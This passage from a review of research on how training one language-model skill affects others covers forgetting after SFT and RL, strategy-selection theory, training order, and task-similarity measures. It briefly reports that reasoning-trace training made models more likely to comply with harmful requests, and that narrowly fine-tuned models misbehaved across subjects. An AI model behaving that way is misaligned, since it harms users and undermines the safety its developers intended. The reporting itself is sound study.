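The average for other reasoning overstates the benefit of SFT. It rose from 30.2% to 45.3% after SFT with traces and to 51.0% after RL, but much of both gains comes from ACPBench. Without that benchmark, the average rose from 36.6% to only 37.5% after SFT, compared with 46.2% after RL. With SFT, a gain in science offset losses in programming and healthcare. The starting score of 10.7% on ACPBench is also doubtful, since a later study measured 54.3% for the same untrained model. The transferability index uses relative changes, so it magnifies gains from such a low start. Without ACPBench, the index for other reasoning is about 15 for RL and about zero for SFT with traces.

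Some of the losses after SFT may reflect a change in how the model answers more than a loss of knowledge. HaluEval questions require a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing would give a score of about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program could not find an answer in most of the model's responses. When Huan and colleagues asked an SFT model for a short resignation email, its response was full of words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which are typical of the traces it was trained on. A user would still find the model worse, but it might need only a little further training to recover.

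Huan and colleagues suggest that SFT does more harm because it changes the model more. They measured how far each model's probabilities for the next token had moved from the original model's, where zero means no change. On IFEval prompts, the figure was 0.283 for SFT without traces and 0.019 for RL. Their measurements of internal features fit this explanation less well, because the size of the shift alone doesn't predict the damage. On non-reasoning tasks, the features had shifted by 38.2 units after SFT with traces and 36.9 after RL, yet the SFT model had the lowest average score and the RL model had the highest. The features of the model trained without traces had shifted by 113.7 units, but its scores had fallen less than those of the model trained with traces.

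### Forgetting after RL

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and found that RL causes forgetting too. They used almost the same problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They tested both models on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. The table shows half the results, in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Gemma | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RL |
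|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse: calling a program correctly | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
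| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest: correct refusals | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

Outside mathematics, RL lowered six of Qwen's 14 scores and ten of Gemma's. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight benchmarks, and on six of those both scores changed by more than two points. For example, RL made Qwen worse at ToolUse and better at MC-TACO, and did the opposite for Gemma.

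The models differ in more than their design. Qwen was a base model, while Gemma was already instruction-tuned and had less to gain from learning to answer in the expected form. Gemma also learned less from the training, gaining an average of about 2 points across the four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 12 for Qwen. The comparison shows that the same training can have different side effects, but not which difference between the models is responsible.

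Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen lost 6.6 points on IFEval after RL, while Huan and colleagues had found a gain of 0.8 with the same base model and nearly the same data. They trained for 200 steps instead of 140, which might have caused more forgetting. But their model also reached only 33.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7% in the earlier study. The two experiments evidently differed in some way that affected mathematics, and the same difference may explain the IFEval results.

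SFT still did more damage in this study. It lowered ten of Qwen's 14 scores outside mathematics and all 14 of Gemma's. Both models scored zero on HaluEval and on a set of science questions after SFT, again apparently because they didn't answer in the expected form. RL could have a similar effect. In one ToolUse example, the original Qwen model made the single correct call to a program that looks up facts about axolotls. After RL, it made the same call but then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the call, so the answer counted as wrong.

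### How favouring some strategies can help one task and harm another

To see what RL had changed, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the strategies that Qwen used before and after training. They collected 16 responses from each version to 240 questions and had another language model group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies across its 16 responses, while the trained model used only one.

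About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the original model's responses to the same question. RL didn't necessarily create these strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from a sample of 16 responses in 44% of cases.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues built a mathematical theory on this observation. It divides the response to a problem into choosing a strategy and carrying it out:

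π(strategy, answer | problem) = π(strategy | problem) × π(answer | problem, strategy)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a choice. During RL, strategies that lead to right answers on the training problems become more probable, and others become less so. These changes carry over to another problem to the extent that the network represents the two problems with the same features. With one training problem, the rule for a target problem is

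new probability ∝ old probability × r^c,

where r is the factor by which the strategy's probability changed on the training problem, and c measures the overlap in features. The symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model chooses strategies a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on both a training problem and a target. Strategies a and b solve the training problem, and after some training, their probabilities on it have risen by 20% and c's has fallen by 80%. If the overlap is 1, the target's probabilities change in the same way, to 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. If it is 0.5, they become about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.09. If it is zero, they stay the same, so there is no transfer. Training harms performance on the target only if the two problems share features and the target needs a strategy that training has made less likely.

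If training continues long enough, with almost no penalty for moving away from the original model, the probability of c on the target goes to zero wherever the overlap is positive. Strategies a and b keep their original proportions, so a ends at 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and b at 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The effect on the target depends on which strategies work there:

| Strategies that work on the target | Chance of choosing one before training | Chance after training |
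|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 |
| a and c | 0.7 | 0.625 |

The last row shows that performance on a target can fall even when one of the favoured strategies works on it. Performance improves only if the share of strategies that work on the target is larger among the favoured strategies than among all strategies. With many training problems, the favoured strategies are those that work on the most problems, with more weight given to problems that share more features with the target.

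SFT is riskier because it reinforces only the strategies in the example solutions. If the solutions all use b, then a disappears along with c, even though a also solves the training problem. The success rate on a target that needs a falls from 0.5 to zero, where RL would have raised it to 0.625. On a target that needs b, it rises from 0.3 to 1, which is higher than after RL. The outcome depends on how well the teacher's strategies suit the target. Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that Gemma lost more than Qwen after SFT because a Qwen model had written the solutions, with strategies closer to those Qwen already tended to use, but they did not test this with a Gemma teacher.

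The theory fits the mixed results, but so far it explains them only after the fact. Nobody measured how much the benchmarks overlap with the training problems or which strategies each one needs. The formula for the target's final score also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on the target. And some failures, such as inventing the rest of a conversation, seem to have little to do with choosing a strategy.

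Results on one programming question give more direct support, though they come from a version of Qwen trained on code as well as mathematics. The task was to sum the differences between all pairs in a long list. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs saved time by sorting the list first. The trained model never solved it because every program it wrote was too slow. Yet single-attempt accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 19.7% to 31.6% after training, so average accuracy can rise even when a model loses a strategy that a few problems need.

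### Longer training and smaller steps

SFT on mathematics does not always damage other abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that some earlier studies stopped training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 solutions with reasoning traces. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at IFEval, much as Huan and colleagues had found after one and a half passes. Over eight passes, scores on several tasks fell at first, then rose above their starting values.

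The next table shows the results after eight passes, in percent, alongside results for three other datasets. Countdown is a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. NuminaMath is a public collection of mathematics problems that Ren and colleagues used as an example of a dataset with low-quality solutions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
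| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The model improved at programming and science after training on Countdown, which involves only simple arithmetic. Ren and colleagues conclude that habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach can transfer without much mathematical content. On most reasoning tasks, removing the reasoning traces from the training data took away most of the gain, so the traces mattered more than the problems. But the model trained without traces did best at following instructions.

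More training steps alone don't explain the recovery. When Ren and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 640, one pass through all the examples gave 59.8% on IFEval, while eight passes through an eighth of them gave 63.4%. Eight passes through the full set, with larger batches, gave 68.9%. Early in training, the model wrote very long responses that kept following unproductive paths. Its responses became shorter as its scores recovered, so part of the early fall may have occurred because the model had only partly learned a way of reasoning.

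The recovery also depended on the model. After the same eight passes, InternLM2.5-20B improved at programming and science, but its IFEval score fell from 51.1% to 46.9%. Ren and colleagues also found that training with traces made even the models that recovered on most tasks more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The size of the training steps also matters. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on specialised datasets and found that a smaller learning rate removed much of the damage to general abilities while performance on the specialised task stayed about the same. Some damage remained in some cases. They also tried other remedies, including LoRA and their own method of giving some tokens less weight in the loss, but none removed the trade-off completely.

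This result complicates the comparison between SFT and RL. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, and so did Cheng, Huang and colleagues. Some of the damage they attribute to SFT may therefore come from the higher learning rate. A fair test would use several learning rates for each method and compare models that had improved equally at mathematics.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, however, a smaller learning rate weakened transfer to other tasks after one pass through the training data. The two findings may be compatible, because small steps can protect abilities that a model already has, but one pass of small steps may be too little for a model to learn a new way of reasoning from long traces.

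### Which abilities improve after training on something else?

Mathematics might be unusual as a source of transfer, or as a target. To find out, Cheng, Hao and colleagues built GURU, a collection of problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025). The simulation problems require the model to predict a program's output, or the input that produced a given output, without running the program. For their main comparison, they used RL to train two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, separately on 3,000 examples from each domain.

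The model improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains. It improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on problems of the same kind. Adding 15,000 examples from the other five domains to a domain's own 3,000 did little or no harm to performance in that domain, and sometimes improved it.

The need for matching data was clearest on logic puzzles about who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full GURU collection scored 39.4%. Two models that other teams had trained from the same base model, mainly on mathematics, scored 1.0% and 0.6%.

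The choice of problems within mathematics also affected transfer. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems from the training data, the 7-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Results on other tasks were mixed. The model's score fell 3.0 points on one set of questions about tables and rose 3.5 points on another.

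Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found a similar asymmetry in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it with RL on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems involve speakers who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles include 36 other types. The table shows percent accuracy at the start and end of training.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
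|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

In this experiment, accuracy in mathematics rose by 18 to 26 points whatever the training domain, so training on mathematics itself helped little more than training on other domains. Training on mathematics helped the other domains much less than training on them helped mathematics. It raised accuracy by 9 points in science and logic and by 4 points on puzzles, far less than training on those domains directly did.

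### Does exposure in pretraining explain the difference?

Both teams suggest that the models improve easily at mathematics and science because they saw so much of these subjects in pretraining. On this view, RL on any domain makes the model better at using what it already knows, while logic and puzzles require it to learn something new. Cheng, Hao and colleagues point to other experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random, so much of the ability must already have been there. But neither team measured how much of each domain was in the pretraining data, and their results have at least two other possible explanations.

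Difficulty is one possible explanation. Within mathematics and code, Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on other domains clearly raised scores on easier benchmarks but raised them considerably less on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. Scores barely rose on the tasks where they started lowest, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. If the logic, simulation and table tasks were harder for these models, they would show the same pattern even if exposure made no difference.

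The format of the answers may also explain some of the gains. The science test in Yang and colleagues' study offers four options, so guessing would get about 25%, but the untrained model scored only about 10%. Many of its responses must have lacked a final answer or been in a form the scoring program couldn't read. After training on mathematics or logic, the model still scored below 25%, so its gains on this test are not evidence of better scientific reasoning. Gains in mathematics may also come partly from learning to finish a solution and mark the answer, which would explain why every source helped by a similar amount.

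Cheng, Hao and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training each model until its accuracy levelled off and by repeating the experiment with the larger model, which follows instructions better. These precautions ensure that a model has learned to present its answers properly in its training domain, but learning this may still help it in other domains.

A direct test needs a model whose pretraining is fully known. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one setting, pretraining included problems with 2 to 20 operations. In a second, it included only the simplest problems, with two operations, and the team varied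 how common these were. They then trained the models with RL on problems from both settings.

RL failed to teach the models to solve problems in the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, RL worked even for problems with 20 operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts had both the right steps and the right answer, so formatting alone does not explain the failures.

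This experiment shows that a little exposure can determine whether RL succeeds, but its setup differs from the GURU study's. Half of the RL problems came from the second setting, so the models had training data for the task they failed to learn. In Yang and colleagues' study, training on logic problems raised accuracy on them from 21% to 98%, so the model must already have had the basic skills it needed. Low exposure might still explain why training on other domains helped so little with logic. Testing that would require varying the exposure to one domain and then using RL only on others.

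### The order of training

Yang and colleagues also used RL to train their model on two domains in succession. The order mattered, as Siboni and Rostami had found for SFT on definitions and critiques. After training on mathematics and then science, the model scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, slightly better than models trained only on mathematics (82.8%) or only on science (38.3%). After training in the reverse order, it scored 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science.

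In the reverse order, training on mathematics made the model lose nearly half of its gains in science, leaving its science accuracy at about the level of guessing. Training on science first also made the model learn less mathematics, even though the later mathematics training could have repaired any harm. In the order that worked, later training on science did not reduce accuracy in mathematics.

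Science and logic training interfered with each other, whichever came first. A model trained only on logic scored 88.1% on the logic test. The score fell to 83.0% when science training came after logic training and to 80.5% when it came before. Accuracy on puzzles changed by less than two points, whatever the model trained on before or after them.

With three domains, the best and worst training orders differed by almost 14 points on average. The table shows percent accuracy for these two orders, for training on each domain alone, and for training on a mixture of all three.

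| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain only, tested on that domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

All three orders with mathematics before science had a higher average than the three with science before mathematics. The same was true when Yang and colleagues replaced logic with puzzles. Mixing the domains gave the best average in both cases and required no search for a good order, but it scored a few points lower in mathematics than the best sequence.

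## What kind of similarity predicts transfer?

In a controlled test on mathematics problems, sharing a solution method with the target predicted transfer much better than sharing a topic. Other measures take less compute and compare the text of two datasets or the gradients they produce. These often find a good source task among many, but they are less reliable at identifying sources that will do harm. Most also give one score for both directions, so they can't represent cases where training on task A helps task B but training on B hurts A.

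### Avoiding a circular explanation

If researchers call two tasks similar because training on one helped with the other, similarity can't explain why it helped. Thorndike and Woodworth's "identical elements" explain transfer only if researchers can name the elements before testing for it, as they can with the letters that two word-marking tasks share.

*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, for example, grouped tasks after the models had been scored. The researchers took ten models' scores on ten tasks and looked for tasks whose scores rose and fell together. Four patterns accounted for about 75% of the variation. The researchers named the first pattern "reasoning" because it included two mathematics tasks and a coding task, but it also included Flipkart reviews. Because patterns like these are derived from the scores, they can summarise the scores but not explain them.

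A useful measure of similarity has to be available before anyone trains on the source task and tests on the target task. People can label tasks by topic or method, or a program can compute a score from the data and the model. Researchers then need to check the measure against transfer results that weren't used to build it.

### Same topic or same method?

Two mathematics problems can share a topic, such as probability, or a method of solution. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues separated the two by pairing each of two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), with each of two methods, double counting and invariant reasoning. Double counting means counting the same collection in two ways. For example, adding up how many hands each guest at a party shook counts every handshake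 twice, so the total must be even. Invariant reasoning relies on a quantity that none of the moves allowed in a problem can change.

This gave four groups of 500 problems, and each group served in turn as the target. For example, when the target was probability problems solved with invariants, the same-method source was combinatorics problems solved with invariants, and the same-topic source was probability problems solved by double counting.

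The rotation matters because some groups may simply be better training material than others. Suppose that accuracy on target τ after training on source σ is

A(σ→τ) = μ + u(σ) + v(τ) + w(σ, τ),

where μ is a constant, u is the general quality of the source, v is the easiness of the target, and w is whatever is specific to the pair. Comparing two sources on one target cancels v. Each group serves once as a same-method source and once as a same-topic source, so averaging over the four targets cancels u. Only the pair-specific part remains.

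Goudarzi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune five base models on 450 worked solutions from one group at a time, with three random seeds. They then repeated the experiment with 800 number theory and geometry problems. The methods in this second experiment were complement reasoning (counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them) and the pigeonhole principle (among 13 people, at least two share a birth month). The table shows percent accuracy in the first experiment, averaged over the four targets, and the advantage of the same-method source in both experiments. Discrepancies of 0.1 are due to rounding.

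| Model | Untuned | Same topic | Same method | Advantage: probability and combinatorics | Advantage: number theory and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.6 | 26.3 | 42.5 | +16.2 | +15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 4.9 | 15.3 | +10.5 | +16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 2.0 | 9.1 | 19.3 | +10.2 | +14.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.7 | 4.1 | 13.2 | +9.1 | +12.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.8 | 3.6 | 11.7 | +8.2 | +13.0 |

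The same-method source won all 40 comparisons (five models and four targets in each experiment). Its advantage averaged 10.8 points in the first experiment and 14.3 in the second. In a check with one seed, the advantage grew from 7.5 points with 150 training problems to 11.4 with 450, while the gain from same-topic training stayed at about two points. With all the weights trained instead of using LoRA, the same-method advantage averaged 11.1 points across four models. The fifth, Mistral, failed to train properly.

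In number theory and geometry, the advantage of same-method over same-topic training averaged 24.7 points on pigeonhole targets but only 3.7 on complement targets. Sharing a method may still matter equally for both. If pigeonhole problems are better training material in general, they raise the same-method score on pigeonhole targets, which widens the advantage, and the same-topic score on complement targets, which narrows it. The two averages would result if sharing a method added 14.2 points and training on pigeonhole problems added 10.5, since 14.2 + 10.5 = 24.7 and 14.2 − 10.5 = 3.7.

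Same-topic problems looked more like the target than same-method problems did. For each target problem, the researchers found the most similar problem statement in each source. In the first experiment, the average embedding similarity of these matches was 0.739 for same-topic sources and 0.705 for same-method sources. In the second, the figures were 0.727 and 0.544. A measure of shared words gave the same order both times. The one exception among the individual targets was combinatorics problems with invariants, which had their closest match slightly more often in the same-method source. The advantage there was the largest in the first experiment.

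These comparisons cover only the problem statements, but the models also trained on the solutions. Solutions that use the same method probably share phrases and a sequence of steps, so comparing the solutions might have favoured the same-method sources.

The problems were also chosen to have one clear method, whereas many ordinary problems allow several. A language model wrote each problem for a given topic and method, then solved it eight times without a hint about the method. Three other models labelled the method of each solution, and the researchers kept only problems on which all three agreed. The generator may also have reused similar templates for a method across topics, which would make the advantage of matching by method larger than in textbook problems. An ordinary collection of probability problems would also include some that share the target's method, which this design deliberately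 excluded. The result shows that method predicts transfer better than topic when the two conflict, at least for these four methods, but not that choosing data by topic works badly in practice.

The idea came from research on people. Goudarzi and colleagues cite Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), who found that experts sort physics problems by principle, such as conservation of energy, while novices sort them by visible features, such as inclined planes. They also cite Gick and Holyoak (1983), who found that people transfer a solution by extracting a common scheme from examples that look different. Gradient training differs from human learning, so these studies suggest the hypothesis but are not evidence for it in language models.

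Outside mathematics, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that when narrow fine-tuning made three models misbehave, the misbehaviour carried over strongly to new subjects within the same task but much less to new tasks.

### Task type as a guide

One simple way to label tasks in advance is by type, such as classifying a text or labelling every word. In *What to Pre-Train on?*, Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) paired 42 source tasks with 11 target tasks that each had at most 1,000 training examples. They trained small added layers and kept the original weights fixed. With RoBERTa, the source raised the target score in 53% of the pairs and lowered it in 44%. Sources of the same type as the target did consistently better, while sources of other types lowered the score on average for eight of the 11 targets.

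In Pruksachatkun and colleagues' experiments, training on SocialIQA first lowered RoBERTa's score on CommonsenseQA, which counted against apparent similarity as a predictor of transfer. But in Poth and colleagues' experiments, it raised the score by 7.3 points, the largest gain from any of the 42 sources. Poth and colleagues used a smaller version of RoBERTa and a gentler training method, so the earlier loss may have come more from failed training runs than from a mismatch between the tasks.

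### Describing a task with a list of numbers

Vu and colleagues looked for a way to choose a source task without trying every pair. They described each task with an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and ranked the source tasks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

They computed two kinds of embedding. For a text embedding, they ran a dataset's inputs through pretrained BERT and averaged the final features over all words and examples. This ignores the labels, so sorting film reviews by sentiment and sorting the same reviews by length would have identical text embeddings.

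For a task embedding, they fine-tuned BERT on the task, then ran the training examples through it again. For each weight θ, they computed

F(θ) = average over examples of (∂ log P(right answer) / ∂θ)².

A large value means small changes to that weight strongly affect the answers. Together, these values describe which parts of the network the task depends on. Vu and colleagues made separate rankings for different parts of BERT and combined them.

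Squaring the gradients discards the direction in which each task would change a weight. Suppose two tasks have gradients (2, −1) and (−2, 1) on a pair of weights. Their squares are both (4, 1), so the cosine similarity is 1, yet any small step that improves one task makes the other worse. A task embedding can therefore show that two tasks use the same weights, but not whether they need those weights to change in the same direction.

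The embeddings still worked fairly well at finding the best source. With 1,000 target examples, task embeddings gave the best of 32 sources an average rank of 4.0 for question answering, 4.4 for word labelling and 8.2 for classification, compared with 16.5 for a random order. Text embeddings did about as well for question answering (4.1) and classification (8.6) but worse for word labelling (8.5). Neither kind predicted that DROP would gain most from word-labelling tasks. That gain may have come from learning a default answer, which we wouldn't expect a measure of task similarity to predict.

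Poth and colleagues tested the same methods on a second model. They measured regret, the percentage by which the best of a method's chosen sources scored below the best source available. The sentence embeddings in the table come from a separate model trained to compare sentences. For the short trial, they fine-tuned each source model briefly on the target and ranked the results.

| How sources were ranked | BERT, one choice | BERT, three choices | RoBERTa, one choice | RoBERTa, three choices |
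|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.1 | 7.5 | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| Size of dataset | 15.2 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Text embeddings | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Sentence embeddings | 3.1 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Task embeddings | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18.2 | 5.8 |
| Short trial | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Task embeddings worked with BERT, but with RoBERTa, using them to pick a single task did worse than picking one at random. The simpler embeddings worked with both models and needed about a hundredth as much computation as a short trial. The comparison slightly favours sentence embeddings, because the model that produced them had already been trained on some of the tasks in the test.

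These results seem to conflict with those of Siboni and Rostami, whose measured transfer map beat embedding similarity. But Siboni and Rostami's tasks all came from one set of papers, whereas Poth and colleagues' tasks differed in subject, format and skill. In such a varied collection, datasets that look alike often require the same skills, so resemblance is a rough guide to transfer. It fails when all the datasets share a subject or when, as in the mathematics experiments, researchers compare datasets that share a subject with datasets that share a method.

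### Comparing gradients

Gradients can show whether two examples push the weights in compatible directions. Suppose that training takes one small step on a source example z, with learning rate η. The loss on a target example z′ then changes by approximately

−η × ⟨gradient on z, gradient on z′⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. A positive product predicts that the step will help, a negative one predicts harm, and zero predicts no effect. In the example with gradients (2, −1) and (−2, 1), the product is −5, so this measure detects the conflict that the squares conceal.

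Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used this idea to pick training examples for a given target. Their method has four steps:

1. Train LoRA matrices on a random 5% of the available data for four passes, and save a copy after each pass.
2. At each saved copy, compute the update that every candidate example would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute the average gradient on a few target examples, and score each candidate by how closely its update matches the direction that lowers the target loss.
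4. Train the final model on the highest-scoring 5% of the candidates.

The score uses cosine similarity instead of the raw product because short answers tend to have larger gradients. With the raw product, the method favoured short examples and performed markedly worse.

Llama-2-7B averaged 49.3% on three benchmarks after training on these examples, compared with 46.0% after training on a random 5%. Choosing examples with similar internal features gave only 42.8%. The selected examples also seemed to match the target's method more than its language. Given a Bengali question about a passage, the gradient method picked an English one, while the two similarity methods Xia and colleagues compared it with picked Bengali examples of other tasks. This is a single illustration, but it agrees with the mathematics results.

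The method depends on some initial training, so it is not strictly a prediction made beforehand. When Xia and colleagues skipped this step and used gradients from the untuned model, the average fell to 46.2%, about the same as random selection. They also note that the method is circular, because the gradients depend on the weights, which depend on the data the method is supposed to select. Training on a random sample only approximately avoids this problem. The formula also adds up the effects of individual examples, so two copies of an example count as twice as useful as one.

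A later comparison was less favourable to the gradient method. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples from 200,000 for each of seven targets. Similarity of internal features did best this time, averaging 46.4%, compared with 44.2% for the gradient method and 42.2% for a random selection balanced across data sources. Xia and colleagues had used only the last token's features, while Ivison and colleagues averaged over all tokens and gave later ones more weight. Such details can evidently matter as much as the choice between similarity and gradients. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that compressing the features in other ways added another 0.7 to 1.5 points.

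The gradient method did best on questions in many languages but scored 19.6% on programming, below the 27.9% from balanced random selection. This is possibly because it selects data to lower the loss on given answers, and lowering that loss does not always make a model's own programs more accurate. Each figure in this comparison comes from one run, except those for the random baselines.

Gradients can also help explain results that feature similarity does not. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes models trained to produce similar features for sentences in different languages. Making the features more similar did not reliably improve performance on later tasks. The gradients for classifying sentences tended to point in a similar direction to those from the earlier training, while the gradients for tagging parts of speech were often perpendicular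 or opposed to them. Both tasks started from the same features, so measuring the features alone could not have distinguished the tasks.

### Predicting the size of a change but not its direction

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which subjects fine-tuning would affect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal features as a much longer list of numbers. Most of the numbers are zero, and each position in the list ideally stands for one concept.

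They first gave the model training questions with and without a few worked examples in the prompt, and noted the 100 entries that changed most. They expected fine-tuning to change many of the same entries, because reading examples should change much the same features as training on them. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 predicted entries were among the 100 that changed most. They then measured how strongly worked examples from each new subject affected the predicted entries. A stronger effect meant a higher score and a larger expected change in accuracy.

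For three models, the score correlated with the actual size of the change at 0.75 or higher. However, Zhang and colleagues calculated this using only a few subjects, chosen because accuracy had changed most or least in them. Leaving out the middle cases tends to raise a correlation, so it might be lower across all 14 subjects.

A high score did not mean a benefit, since accuracy fell on nearly every subject. For Qwen, it fell most in engineering (9.8 points), chemistry (6.4) and physics (5.2), which all use a lot of mathematics, and by only 0.2 points in law. Zhang and colleagues say their method predicts the size of a change but not its sign. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for very different tasks, where training on one did more damage to the other when the two shared a larger number of important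 components. Overlap inside the network may therefore show how strongly training will affect a target task, but not whether the effect will be good.

The method worked poorly for reinforcement learning, which has no given answers to use as worked examples. The correlation became strong when Zhang and colleagues used the features that had actually changed, but those are known only after training.

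### When A helps B and B hurts A

Siboni and Rostami found that training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions hurt performance on definitions. A symmetric score, such as cosine similarity, is the same in both directions, so it must predict the wrong sign in one direction for pairs like this. Across all their task pairs on Qwen3-32B, the effects in one direction had a correlation of only 0.30 with the effects in the other.

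A signed score doesn't solve this problem by itself. The basic gradient product can be negative, but it is also the same in both directions. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, starting at 0, and its loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A moves w to 1, which lowers the loss on B from 9 to 4. Training on B moves w to 3, which raises the loss on A from 1 to 4. At the start, both losses fall as w rises, so the gradient product predicts help in both directions. That is correct for the first steps, but training on B continues well past w = 1, the best value for A.

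Xia and colleagues' version of the score is not exactly symmetric, because it compares the source's update, after the training algorithm has adjusted it, with the target's plain gradient. They tested how well the score selects examples, not whether it can identify pairs like this one.

A symmetric score can rank the sources for each target correctly even when transfer between two tasks is stronger in one direction than the other. This may happen if some targets gain more than others from every source, which helps explain how embeddings can be used to choose good sources but provide little information about harm. However, no symmetric score can rank the sources correctly for every target if task A gains more from B than from C, B gains more from C than from A, and C gains more from A than from B. The score s would need s(A,B) > s(A,C), s(B,C) > s(A,B) and s(A,C) > s(B,C), which is impossible.

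Vu and colleagues left asymmetric measures for later work. An alternative is to run small experiments. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines descriptions of a dataset with measurements from a short trial run to predict the result of a full one. Over more than 1,300 runs on one Qwen model, its predictions were better than those made by extending the early results. But the method predicts how a run will turn out, not specifically how one task affects another. For effects between tasks, Siboni and Rostami found that they could select mixtures nearly as well with 24 fine-tuning runs, which took about 22 GPU-hours on their largest model, as with their full set of runs. Such measurements can guide a developer's choice, but they don't show what the tasks share that makes one help or harm the other.

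## Why does a related source task help?

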